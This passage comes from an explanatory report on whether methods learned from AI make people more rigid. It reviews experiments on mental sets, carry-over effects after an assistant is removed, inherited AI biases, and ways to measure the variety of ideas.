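| Showed the learned sequence | 3 of 33 | 3 of 33 | 9% |

Pope-Caldwell and Washburn write that the video made students 24 times as likely to use the shortcut, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Among students who watched the video, 71% mostly used the shortcut, compared with 9% of the other group, so they were about eight times as likely to do so.

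Most students evidently could have used the shortcut from the beginning but had not tried it. Pope-Caldwell and Washburn conclude that the students were reluctant to explore, perhaps because they assumed that the first method that worked would remain the best. But the video may have shown students that the shortcut was allowed, as well as that it worked. Students who thought the experimenter wanted the full sequence would also have held back until they saw it. Pope-Caldwell and Washburn acknowledge that they could not distinguish students who believed they could not use the shortcut from those who believed they should not, although no student's written answers suggested deliberate avoidance.

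Ten of the 34 students who saw the shortcut demonstrated still used it on fewer than 1% of trials. When they described the task afterwards, only two of the ten mentioned that the triangle sometimes appeared early, so some of the others may not have understood what the video showed, rather than being unwilling to use the shortcut. Students also had a reason to keep using the sequence, because it worked on every trial, while the shortcut worked on half of them and a wrong click lost them three seconds.

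An easier version of the task shows how much the length of a test matters. Watzek, Pope and Brosnan (2019), in *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys but not humans show cognitive flexibility*, kept the squares on the screen, so people no longer had to remember where the squares were. After 48 trials, 13% of the 56 students who passed the training had used the shortcut on over 5% of the trials that offered it. After 192 trials, 39% had. Those who took up the shortcut typically did so at about the 43rd opportunity, so a test with ten critical problems would have classed nearly all of them as rigid. Students also made more mistakes with the full sequence just after using the shortcut, which means that switching back and forth made them less accurate.

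All 27 monkeys that completed the same task used the shortcut, most at the first opportunity. They had needed hundreds or thousands of training trials, compared with about 56 for the students. Watzek and colleagues suspect that people put the rule into words within a few trials and so hold on to it more firmly. If so, a method that someone copies from an AI without really learning it might be easier to give up than one they worked out themselves.

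The LS-DS task has no extinction problems, so it cannot show whether people would keep using the sequence after it stopped working.

### Scoring habits in computer code

Any test for a mental set has to establish that people knew the better method or could have found it. To check this, Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving*, asked 129 Python programmers to write a short piece of code and then tick the functions they knew on a checklist. Each of four steps in the code had an indirect solution and a direct one that a published style guide recommends. The researchers recorded a mental set when someone wrote the indirect solution but had ticked the direct one.

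| Step | Indirect solution | Direct solution | People with this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check what type of data a value is | `type` | `isinstance` | 26 |
| Go through the letters of a word | a loop | a list comprehension or a `lambda` function | 19 |
| Number the items in a list | `range` | `enumerate` | 17 |
| Add up a list of numbers | a loop that adds them one by one | `sum` | 14 |

By this rule, 57 of the 129 (44%) had at least one set. They had been using Python for 25 months on average, compared with 37 months for the others. The extra year gave the others more time to learn the direct solutions, which may explain the difference even though Crooks and McNeil found that practice reduces flexibility.

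At least a week later, 39 of the 57 completed the main experiment. They solved four similar tasks, with instructions to write the most efficient code they could, and then four more. Between the two sets, some saw the editor's colours switch from light to dark or the reverse, some saw the switch and were also told to forget the earlier tasks, and the rest continued without interruption. Only two people moved from an indirect to a direct solution, and both were in the uninterrupted group. The two intervention groups together had only 29 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but its results give no reason to expect one.

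The checklist is a good idea that an evaluator could borrow, but someone may recognise the name of a function without knowing that it is the better choice here. The direct solution is also not always better in every respect. One participant thought that the shorter code would be harder to understand when looking for errors. The experiment had no practice phase and the programmers arrived with their habits, so it shows that such habits exist and are hard to break, but not how they form.

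### Habits that people bring to ChatGPT

The same limitation applies to *Trapped by Expectations* (Liu, Karimnazarov and White, 2025), although its subject sounds much closer to the claim about AI. The study looked for functional fixedness in the way people use ChatGPT. Each of 450 online workers got one of six decision tasks, such as ranking three diets or deciding whether cities should use surveillance cameras. They first said what they expected ChatGPT to be able to do, then sent it at least four messages and wrote an answer.

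Liu and colleagues treated it as a sign of fixedness when people's expectations of ChatGPT correlated with their earlier use of ChatGPT, search engines or voice assistants. For example, people who used search engines more expected less help from ChatGPT with summarising information, and people who used voice assistants more expected less help with decisions. These correlations were all close to 0.1 in size, so past use accounted for only about 1% of the variation in people's expectations.

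The differences in behaviour were easier to see. People who searched the web almost daily wrote longer messages (a median of 60 characters, against 23 for those who searched less than once a week). Almost daily users of ChatGPT changed their wording more from one message to the next than people who rarely or never used it. When a reply was worse than people expected, their next message tended to be longer and to contain more distinct words. A weakness in the main variable is that the paper gives two incompatible figures for the share of participants who had used ChatGPT only occasionally or never (58% and 37%).

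Liu and colleagues measured fixed habits that people brought to an AI, such as typing search terms into a chatbot as they would into a search engine, rather than fixedness that the AI had caused. The tasks had no correct answers and no simpler solution for people to miss, so it is unclear whether any of these habits did harm. Because everyone had to consult ChatGPT, the study could not show whether people had a mental set for consulting it. Regular users varied their wording, but this is not evidence against such a set, which concerns whether people consult ChatGPT rather than how they phrase their questions.

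### The experiment that is missing

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people practise a method supplied by an AI and then attempt critical and extinction problems. Haq and colleagues gave arithmetic problems with shortcuts to AI models, but not to people who had learned a method from an AI.

The nearest match is *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), a study of how strategies spread. In it, 1,155 people collected points by moving through networks. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards, and only one of the 600 people in groups without machines discovered it. In 15 other groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had learned the strategy. People in each later generation watched and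 copied a player from the previous one, without knowing whether that player was a machine. In nine of the 15 groups, people were still using the strategy in the last generation, which included no machines.

People can therefore learn a method from a machine, keep it and pass it on. But keeping this method was sensible because it was the best available, and Brinkmann and colleagues did not include networks in which it failed. A test for a mental set requires such extinction problems, which they could have provided by adding a few networks in which the early losses brought no later gains.

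### A proposed experiment

The details of this proposed design would need a pilot study. The design keeps the arithmetic of Luchins's puzzle but changes the story and the numbers. A shop has to increase its stock of bolts by an exact amount. Its supplier delivers sealed boxes in three sizes, and the shop can also send back boxes it already has. The practised method is to take one large box and return one medium and two small ones.

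| Problem | Large | Medium | Small | Bolts needed | Practised method gives | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 96 | 17 | 6 | 67 | 67 | none |
| Critical | 57 | 26 | 5 | 21 | 21 | medium − small |
| Extinction | 80 | 31 | 4 | 27 | 41 | medium − small |

Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups. The first group would work out the method alone over ten practice problems, with a hint for anyone who gets stuck. The second would learn it from a human instructor through a chat window. The third would learn it from an AI assistant through a similar window, with the same explanation, word for word. The second and third groups could go back to their teacher during any of the ten problems. The fourth group would get no training in the method and would spend the same time on unrelated puzzles, such as fitting meetings into a timetable.

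People who needed the hint or never mastered the method should stay in the analysis. Dropping them would leave only the best solvers in the first group, making the comparison between groups unfair.

Everyone would then solve two critical problems, two extinction problems and one control problem, a new kind of puzzle that neither the practised method nor the timetable practice would help with. Half of each group would have access to an AI assistant during this test. The assistant would always suggest the practised method, so it would be right on the critical problems and wrong on the extinction problems. Researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that the assistant was set up this way. They should also record when people consult the assistant, because consulting it before reading the numbers is different from consulting it after a failed attempt.

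At the end, the researchers could borrow the video from the LS-DS task. They would show everyone a simpler solution, tell them that any method is allowed, and set two more critical problems. People who then switch were able to use the simpler method earlier but hadn't found it or hadn't felt free to use it. People who understand the demonstration and still don't switch probably prefer the long method.

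Professionals may find a puzzle about bolts irrelevant, and some kinds of work offer more natural critical problems. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes research by Weber and colleagues in which many people who were given easy whole-number counts converted them back into probabilities. Suppose that 8 of 10 sick patients test positive, and so do 95 of 990 healthy ones. The chance that a patient with a positive test is sick is 8 out of 103, or about 8%. A doctor who has learned a formula for such questions may turn every count into a percentage first. This longer method still gives the right answer, so researchers using this problem would have to devise a separate extinction problem.

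#### How many people it needs

Suppose that 50% of people taught by a person use the long method on the first critical problem. Researchers would need about 170 people per group, or 680 across four groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% among people taught by an AI, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

The 170 people per group include both those who had an assistant during the test and those who didn't. To compare the two taught groups only among people without an assistant, researchers would need 170 such people in each group. They would need 1,360 people in total to get the same precision for people with and without an assistant in every group. They should also name their main comparison in advance. If they give equal weight to three comparisons and adjust for the added risk of false positives, they would need about 225 people per group.

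A pilot study should check the starting rate of 50%, because too much practice could hide a difference between the groups. After ten practice problems, none of Crooks and McNeil's students used the shortcut on both early critical problems. If nearly everyone taught by a person uses the long method in the pilot, the AI group will have little room to score higher, and the researchers should cut the practice to a few problems.

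Finding no difference would not prove that the AI has no effect, because with 170 people per group, the true difference could plausibly be up to about ten percentage points above or below the observed one.

#### What the results would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All three trained groups use the long method more than the untrained group, and to the same extent | Practice produces a set, and the source of the method makes little difference |
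| Both taught groups use it more than people who found it themselves | Being taught makes people more rigid, whoever does the teaching |
| Without an assistant, people taught by the AI use it more than people taught by a person | A method is harder to drop when it comes from an AI |
| Without an assistant, people taught by the AI use it less than people taught by a person | A method is easier to drop when it comes from an AI, perhaps because people learn it less thoroughly |
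| People use it on critical problems but solve the extinction problems | They are saving effort and can change when they need to |
| The taught groups differ only when an assistant is available, and people taught by the AI accept more of its wrong answers | Learning from the AI has encouraged people to consult it and accept its answers |
| One group also does worse on the control problem | Tiredness, low motivation or a difference in ability may explain its other results |

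Only the third result would directly support the claim that learning methods from AI makes people more rigid than learning them from other people. The first result would still matter to an employer whose staff learn most of their methods from AI, but the remedy would be more varied practice, and switching to human teachers would not help.

People might also accept the assistant's wrong answers because they came to trust it during practice, when its method worked all ten times. Trust is a weaker explanation here, because anyone who adds up the boxes will see the mistake. Someone who sees it on the first extinction problem and still accepts the same advice on the second is much more likely to have a fixed habit than someone who accepts a wrong answer only once.

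### How the experiment could go wrong

Tired people fall back on methods they already know. If the trained groups work longer or harder than the untrained group before the test, the effects of fatigue will look like a mental set. The untrained group's timetable puzzles should take as much time and effort as the practice problems. The researchers can check this by asking people how tired they are just before the test.

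People may be especially likely to lose motivation when an assistant they have been using is taken away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people practised fractions with an AI, which researchers then removed without warning. They went on to do worse and give up sooner than people who had never had it. Some of them may simply have been annoyed at losing it. Participants in the proposed experiment should therefore know from the start when the assistant will be available.

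Paying people for good answers motivates them but could also increase the persistence that the experiment measures. Pope-Caldwell, Deffner and colleagues (2024), in *Variability and harshness shape flexible strategy-use*, argue that leaving a method that works is worthwhile mainly when conditions change unpredictably and mistakes do little harm. They tested this on 299 adults with a game in which players chose among four jars of water to put out a forest fire. In some rounds the water tube leaked, which made a poor choice more harmful. When the jars' yields kept changing, the leak made players somewhat less willing to leave a jar that was doing well. The effect was small, and in the first of the two studies its plausible range included zero. Even so, a bonus for short solutions would be safer than a fine for wrong ones.

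Shulman's objection to the water-jar test, that sticking with a learned method can save time, applies here too. Suppose the practised method takes 18 seconds, the simpler one takes 6, and finding the simpler one takes an extra 30. Looking for it saves time only if at least three such problems remain, and a participant who doesn't know how many are left has no reason to look. Researchers should tell participants how many problems are left and include enough for a search to save time.

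*Perseveration on cognitive strategies* (Weis and Kunde, 2023) shows how much apparent rigidity can come from differences in speed and accuracy between strategies. In earlier experiments that offered a choice between working mentally and using a tool, 54% of people chose the same option more than 90% of the time. Weis and Kunde asked participants to compare two shapes by rotating one, either in their heads or on a screen by pressing a key. They adjusted the key for each person so that it was as accurate as mental rotation, but it was still about half a second faster, and people used it on 63% of trials. When they also matched the speeds, with a new group of 54 people, use of the key fell to 53% and there was no longer clear evidence that people favoured one strategy. Researchers running the proposed experiment should therefore time each person on both methods at the end, and check whether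 those who kept to the long method gained least from the short one.

Finally, the assistant may reveal the simpler solution. If an ordinary chatbot points out that a medium box minus a small one is enough, participants in the AI group will look flexible even if they didn't find the solution themselves. The scripted assistant avoids this but is less realistic, so it would help to add a smaller group that uses an ordinary chatbot and to save every reply.

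The researchers would need to run each test problem through that chatbot many times beforehand, because its answers may be hard to predict. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, without extended reasoning, on 30 well-known riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it. The models got 85% of the real riddles right but only 51% of the altered ones, mostly because their answers still assumed a trick. People got 51% of the real riddles right and 81% of the altered ones. Newer models, or the same ones with extended reasoning, may do better.

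Fascendini and colleagues also found that models did worse on an altered riddle when they had memorised the original more closely. It is a good idea to use bolts and new numbers because Luchins's jars have been in textbooks for decades, and a chatbot that recognises them might give the shortcut on a critical problem or suggest one where none exists.

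## Testing what remains after the AI is taken away

The experiment with bolts would show how people approach a problem minutes after learning a method. Many employers and teachers have the broader worry that people who have used AI for a while will do worse when they have to work without it. A *carry-over* is an effect of AI use that remains when the person works without AI. A mental set for a method learned from AI would be one kind of carry-over, but people can also score poorly without AI for reasons unrelated to fixedness.

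### Before, with and after

The usual test has three stages. Researchers test everyone without AI, then let a randomly chosen half work with AI while the other half (the control group) do the same work alone, and finally test everyone without AI again. They estimate the effect of having used AI as:

(after − before) in the AI group − (after − before) in the control group

Suppose that trainee claims handlers judge these shares of claims correctly:

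| Group | Before | Middle stage | After | Change from before to after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 60% | 85% | 63% | +3 points |
| Control group | 60% | 65% | 70% | +10 points |

The estimate is 3 − 10 = −7 points, because the AI group's unaided score rose by 3 points and the score of the group that practised alone rose by 10. The AI group's score fell by 22 points when the AI was removed, but these trainees had not lost any skill, since they still did slightly better alone than they had at the start.

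The AI group's results alone can't rule out that AI did harm, because people often get better at a task simply by repeating it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, people who never asked for AI help improved substantially between the first stage and the last.

In *The Forest for the Trees* (Szőcs, Zhou and Wu, 2025), 97 people chose colours for a row of squares to earn as many points as possible. They played three rounds alone, six with AI suggestions and three more alone. Scores rose by 7.8 points with AI and dropped by 5.3 after it was removed, so about a third of the gain seems to have remained. But the study compared two kinds of AI advice and had no group that played entirely without AI, so twelve rounds of unaided practice might have raised scores just as much.

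Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so researchers could also compare the after scores alone. Subtracting the before scores corrects for chance differences between the groups but adds noise. If before and after scores correlate at r and vary equally, subtraction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 2(1 − r), which reduces it only when r is above 0.5. Adjusting for the before scores by regression multiplies the variance by 1 − r², which never increases it in a large sample. A short, easy first test usually correlates weakly with the final one, so regression is the safer choice.

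*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes how to apply this design to people who check facts with AI. It separates the later effect of past AI use from the immediate drop in performance when the tool is removed, which is the 22-point fall in the example. A large immediate drop may only mean that the AI was useful.

The choice of control group also affects the conclusion. In a hypothetical example from Trattner, people score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising alone and 60% after an unrelated activity. AI use then looks neutral compared with practising alone, but helpful compared with not practising. To find out whether AI has made people worse than they were, researchers also need the group that didn't practise.

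Trattner also recommends using new questions at each stage and rotating them among participants, so that a harder final test doesn't look like a loss of skill. The final test should come after a delay of, for example, one or two weeks, and the analysis should account for people who drop out. Researchers who want to show that AI use was harmless should decide beforehand the largest effect they would consider unimportant, then check whether the results rule out anything larger.

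### Losing an assistant partway through a test

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, published by Grace Liu and colleagues in April 2026, reports three experiments, including the fractions experiment mentioned earlier. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online and randomly assigned them to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-5. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone had three problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

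In Experiment 1, 354 people worked on twelve fraction problems before the test. The AI group then solved 57% of the test problems, and the control group solved 74% (d = −0.45). The AI group also skipped more test problems (20% versus 11%).

That comparison has a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to make sure everyone could do basic fractions, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%). If both groups had started with the same share of weak solvers, about 44 of them remained in the AI group's results. If those 44 solved none of the test problems, the other 141 people would have scored 75%, about the same as the control group. The exclusions could therefore account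 for the whole gap.

In Experiment 2, the researchers fixed this by giving everyone three easy fraction problems before anyone had AI and excluding people who solved none. The exclusions now removed similar shares of both groups, 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and took it away before the test, so that both groups lost something from their screens. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77% (d = −0.20).

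In Experiment 3, people answered five questions about short texts, either with or without AI, and then three more alone. They had first answered one question unaided, and the researchers excluded those who got it wrong.

| Experiment | People analysed (AI / control) | Solved (AI / control) | Skipped (AI / control) | Solved, of those attempted (AI / control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 185 / 120 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 83% |
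| 2, fractions | 308 / 277 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| 3, reading | 85 / 83 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

The last column follows from the other two, because the researchers counted a skipped problem as wrong. The difference in skipping in Experiment 2 could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that AI reduces persistence with fractions is weak. The evidence is stronger for reading, where the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip. The AI groups did somewhat worse even on the problems they attempted, so skipping does not seem to explain the whole difference.

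Experiment 2 provides the best estimate for fractions. The effect is small, one fewer correct answer for every five or six people, with a plausible range for d of −0.36 to −0.03. An evaluator would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size from the final scores.

Even this small effect may partly reflect the choice of questions. One of the three test problems in both fraction experiments, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, was identical to a practice problem. People in the control group had already tried to work it out, while many in the AI group had probably only copied the answer. The control group had also practised eleven fraction problems without the AI, so it may have gained skill that the AI group didn't, even if the AI group lost none.

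#### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

After Experiment 2, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved on the test | Change from the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly to get answers | 189 | 65% | −11 points |
| For hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | +11 points |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | +1 point |

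People chose how to use the assistant, and those who chose differently may have differed in skill or motivation to begin with, so the results don't show that asking for answers is harmful or that asking for hints is safe. The people who never used the assistant worked without AI, just as the control group did, yet they scored 12 points higher. Avoiding an assistant cannot have given them an advantage over people who had none, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated. Grace Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between these groups on the first test, but three easy fractions would reveal only large differences. They acknowledge that this comparison is not necessarily causal. To find out whether hints are safer, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an assistant that gives only hints or one that gives answers.

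The changes in the last column also don't measure how much skill anyone gained or lost, because the final problems were harder than the first ones. But both groups took the same tests, so the changes can still be used in the calculation from the three-stage design. The AI group as a whole fell by about 4 points and the control group rose by 1, so the estimate is about −5 points, close to the simple difference of −6.

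#### Experiments that found no loss

In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) had 1,174 adults in Argentina answer an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, with or without an AI assistant. They then asked everyone to explain the cause of the problem and recall details of the case without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse than those who had worked alone, and among people with less education, those who had used AI did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations). Participants could earn the equivalent of about $18 for good work on both parts, which gave them a reason to keep trying without the assistant. But the questions were about the case they had just studied, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have handled a new one.

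In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI raised scores while it was available but made no reliable difference in later rounds without it. People who scored higher with AI tended to score lower alone (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). This may be because AI held back those who relied on it most, or because less skilled people relied on it more from the start. The AI users also rated their own success in the unaided round higher than the comparison group rated theirs, so self-ratings are not a reliable measure of how well people manage alone.

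### A skill that people never learned

*The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an AI's predictions keep people from learning an unfamiliar task. In the study, 291 people in Britain each made 60 investment choices. Before every choice, four fictional experts said whether the market would be high or low. Some experts were more reliable in a good economy and others in a bad one. People saw the outcome after each choice, so they could gradually work out whom to believe.

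For the first 30 choices, about half the participants also saw predictions from a machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time. The predictions then stopped without warning. The task was new to everyone, so the researchers gave no pretest and relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable.

| Choices | Best option chosen, with the model at first | Best option chosen, never with the model |
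|---|---|---|
| First 30 | 71.7% | 60.2% |
| Last 30 | 61.9% | 65.1% |

People who never had the model improved with practice. Those who had it did much better at first, but 3.2 points worse than the others once it was gone. Over all 60 choices they still did better, 66.8% to 62.7%, so a firm that expected to lose the model only briefly might reasonably accept the loss of skill.

The gap after removal was largest in the first ten choices (about 5 points) and had shrunk to about 1 or 2 points by the last five. We would expect this if people had not yet learned the task and began to learn it once they had to. The main test appears to treat each person's 30 choices as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

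While the model was available, people overruled it less and less often. They did not get better at recognising its mistakes and, if anything, became less likely to overrule its wrong predictions. They may have been forming a habit of deferring, or sensibly trusting a model that was far more accurate than they were.

The model's first prediction was wrong for 12% of the people who had the model. These people overruled it more often afterwards, and after it was removed they chose the best option 65.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the others. Bauer and colleagues conclude that an early error protected people's learning. The comparison is fair because chance decided who saw the error, but it rests on about 18 people and is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

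### Repeating an AI's mistakes alone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, provided the first clear evidence that people repeat an AI's systematic error after the AI is gone. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had a fictional disease. For half of the participants, more dark cells than light meant the patient had the disease, and for the rest, more light cells than dark did. Everyone had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly before starting.

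A fictional AI labelled most samples correctly but was always wrong about one kind. Under the first version of the rule, it called samples with 40% dark cells positive, although they were visibly more light than dark. Experiment 1 tested 169 students only while the AI was present. In Experiment 2, with 199 people, the AI group classified 60 samples with the AI and then 25 without it, while the control group worked alone throughout. In Experiment 3, all 197 people worked both with and without the AI, some starting with it and others without it. The table shows the errors on the kind of sample the AI always got wrong.

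| Experiment and stage | Errors in the group that started with AI | Errors in the group that started alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1, only stage | 22% | 7% |
| 2, first stage | 35% | 6% |
| 2, second stage, both groups alone | 18% | 5% |
| 3, first stage | 37% | 7% |
| 3, second stage, groups swapped | 33% (now alone) | 37% (now with AI) |

In Experiment 3, the group that lost its AI made almost as many of these errors afterwards as before. Working alone first did not protect people either, because the other group made just as many once it had the AI's help.

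People had evidently changed where they drew the line between positive and negative, rather than becoming careless in general, because they made very few errors on other kinds of sample. To test this, Vicente and Matute added new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the original rule could not classify. In Experiment 2, people who had worked with the AI classified 58% of them in the direction of its error, compared with 43% in the control group. In Experiment 3, the figures were 74% for people who had already worked with the AI and 53% for people who had not yet met it. The AI had never labelled samples of this kind, so people could not have been recalling its answers.

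Vicente and Matute consider another explanation, that people were slow to start examining the samples again after leaving the work to the AI. If so, errors should have fallen during the second stage. In Experiment 2, errors did drop when the AI was removed, but in Experiment 3 they stayed high across 40 samples. This makes learning the more likely explanation, at least for some people. Individual error rates varied widely, which suggests that a minority made the AI's error often while many rarely did.

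These people had shown during practice that they could apply the correct rule, then used a worse one on samples that were easy to classify at a glance with the correct rule. This is close to failing an extinction problem. It differs from Luchins's experiment in that the AI gave only answers, and people had to pick up the faulty rule from them. The researchers describe no feedback after the practice, so some participants may have assumed that the AI knew something about the disease that they didn't. Yet 81% of the people in Experiment 3 said that they had noticed mistakes in its advice. If the researchers had reminded everyone of the original rule before the second stage and the errors had continued, misplaced respect for the AI's knowledge would have become a less likely explanation and a fixed habit a more likely one.

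### Why people might do worse without AI

These experiments suggest different reasons why people might score low after the AI is taken away. Bauer and colleagues' participants seem not to have learned the task, while Vicente and Matute's seem to have learned a wrong rule. People who give up on reading comprehension questions may have the skill but lack the persistence. Experienced people might also lose a skill, as some researchers suspect has happened to endoscopists who regularly work with AI.

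| Explanation | Typical pattern | Extra measure |
|---|---|---|
| They never learned the skill | They are no worse than at the start, but people who practised alone have improved | A group that does no practice, and a period of feedback to see whether the AI users catch up |
| They lost a skill they had | They score below their own earlier level on equally hard questions | A test before they begin to use AI, repeated over months |
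| They give up sooner | They skip or guess more, but are as accurate as others on what they seriously attempt | Records of time and skips, and payment for right answers in a random half of each group |
| They learned a wrong rule | They make the AI's particular errors and do well on other questions | AI systems with opposite errors for different groups, and new borderline cases |

Only following a wrong rule resembles a mental set for a method, because the person uses one approach when a better one is within reach. Someone who never learned a skill, or has lost it, has no better approach available, and someone who gives up early doesn't use any approach long enough to get stuck in it.

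The causes can also occur together, as when a person who has copied answers for an hour has learned little and also loses patience quickly. Paying a random half of each group for correct answers would help separate the two. If payment closes the gap between the AI group and the control group, the AI group had the skill but wasn't trying. If both groups try harder and the gap remains, a lack of skill is more likely.

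The most convincing way to identify a learned rule is to give groups AIs that make opposite errors. Suppose one group's AI overestimates the cost of water damage in insurance claims and another's underestimates it. If the first group then sets its estimates too high without the AI and the second sets them too low, neither laziness nor lack of practice can explain the difference. The researchers would have to correct both groups' false impressions before anyone returned to real claims.

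Researchers could also test for a mental set for consulting AI by adding a last stage in which the AI is available again but optional. This stage would include some questions that people have just shown they can answer alone. Someone who still consults the AI on those questions and accepts its wrong answers may well have such a set.

### Weeks and months later

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so they cannot show how long an effect lasts. The longer studies have mixed results.

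Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who could use it earlier scored 6.7 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead. The essays they wrote without AI were also better in style and relevance.

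Many of these students had asked the AI to explain ideas, and as a group they spent less time writing and more time reading. That may be why they learned more, while people who copied answers to fraction problems did not. This explanation fits the finding that students who had used AI to explain ideas kept their gains on the test, while those who had it write for them lost the short-term improvement in their essays. But again, the students had chosen how to use it.

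Grace Liu and colleagues cite two other experiments that found harm to students. In one, undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse later. In the other, high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored higher on mathematics practice but lower on a later exam without it. PsyPost reports that these students thought they had learned as much as their classmates. Students given a version designed to guide them largely avoided the harm, but scored no higher on the exam than students who had not had AI.

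The longest experiment lasted three months. Knowledge at Wharton describes how Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani gave more than 200 chess students automatic tips from an AI and let a random half ask for more help whenever they liked. Students who could ask improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others, and the gap remained weeks after training ended. Both groups had some AI help, so the experiment shows the effect of adding help on demand, not the effect of AI help overall.

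The chess students' behaviour during training may be more relevant to habit. They asked for little help at first, but by the end they were asking the AI for the best move every three or four moves. In interviews they said they knew this would hurt their learning, and in INSEAD Knowledge the researchers describe them as fully aware that they relied on it too much. A growing mental set for consulting AI would produce this pattern, and the students evidently did not ask because they thought it was good for their chess. But asking still gave them the best move, so a simple preference for winning the current game could also explain it. A test to separate these explanations would have to include positions the students could easily solve alone.

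Trattner summarises two further studies over longer periods. In one, researchers followed 26,811 secondary students in China for 30 months and estimated that using AI raised their homework scores and lowered their exam scores. The students were not randomly assigned, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers accounted for other differences between early and late users. In the other, people checked facts in conversation with an AI over four weeks. Their accuracy on new items just after using the AI declined from week to week, but the study had no comparison group without AI, so we can't tell whether it would have declined anyway.

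None of these longer studies randomly assigned experienced staff to work with or without AI, and students who fail to learn a skill are a poor guide to what happens to professionals who already have it. An organisation about to introduce an assistant could run such a trial by giving it to a random half of its staff three months before the rest, and testing everyone without it at the start and end of those three months.

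If the staff have already used AI for years, it is too late to test them before they start. The organisation could instead ask a random half to work without it for a month, then test everyone alone on new cases. If the half who took the break do better, practice has restored or built some skill. If both halves make the same errors as the assistant, and similar professionals who have never used it don't, a plausible explanation is that the staff learned a wrong rule from it.

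## Measuring whether people consider fewer options

The tests described so far use problems with a right answer or a known better method, but many decisions have neither. For example, a council that wants less litter in its park has no answer key to check its options against. A researcher who suspects that AI has narrowed the council's thinking therefore has to compare lists of options with each other. The lists can show both widening and narrowing, because an assistant may lengthen each person's list while making everyone's lists more alike.

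### Measures of variety

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, scored people's sketches with four measures that also work for written ideas:

- **Fluency** is the number of ideas a person produces.
- **Variety** = (kinds of idea in the person's list − 1) ÷ (kinds in all the lists − 1). Raters sort the ideas into kinds without knowing who had AI. Someone whose ideas are all of one kind scores 0.
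- **Originality** of an idea = 1 − (other people who had an idea of that kind ÷ all other people). An idea that nobody else had scores 1.
- **Design fixation score** = features copied from an example shown beforehand ÷ features of the example that raters look for.

Suppose three council officers list ways to reduce litter without AI, and three others do so with it.

| Officer | Without AI | Officer | With AI |
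|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more bins, fines | 4 | more bins, fines, posters, volunteer clean-ups |
| 2 | volunteer clean-ups, a deposit on cups | 5 | more bins, fines, posters, school visits |
| 3 | school visits, less packaging at the kiosk | 6 | more bins, fines, posters, volunteer clean-ups |

The six lists contain seven kinds of idea. The table below compares each officer's originality with the other two in the same group.

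| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds per officer | 2 | 4 |
| Average variety | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Average originality | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Kinds from two officers together, on average | 4 | 4.7 |
| Kinds from all three officers | 6 | 5 |

Each officer with AI has a more varied list than an officer without it, and any two of them together still have slightly more kinds of idea than two officers without it. But three officers with AI together have fewer kinds of idea than three without it. Researchers should therefore report the result for groups the size of the team that makes the decision.

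The count also depends on how finely raters sort the ideas. In *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* (Oppenheimer and Patterson, 2025), five people sorted the same list of uses for a nail, and their counts ranged from 22 to 158 kinds. It is safer to use several raters and check that the conclusion holds for each.

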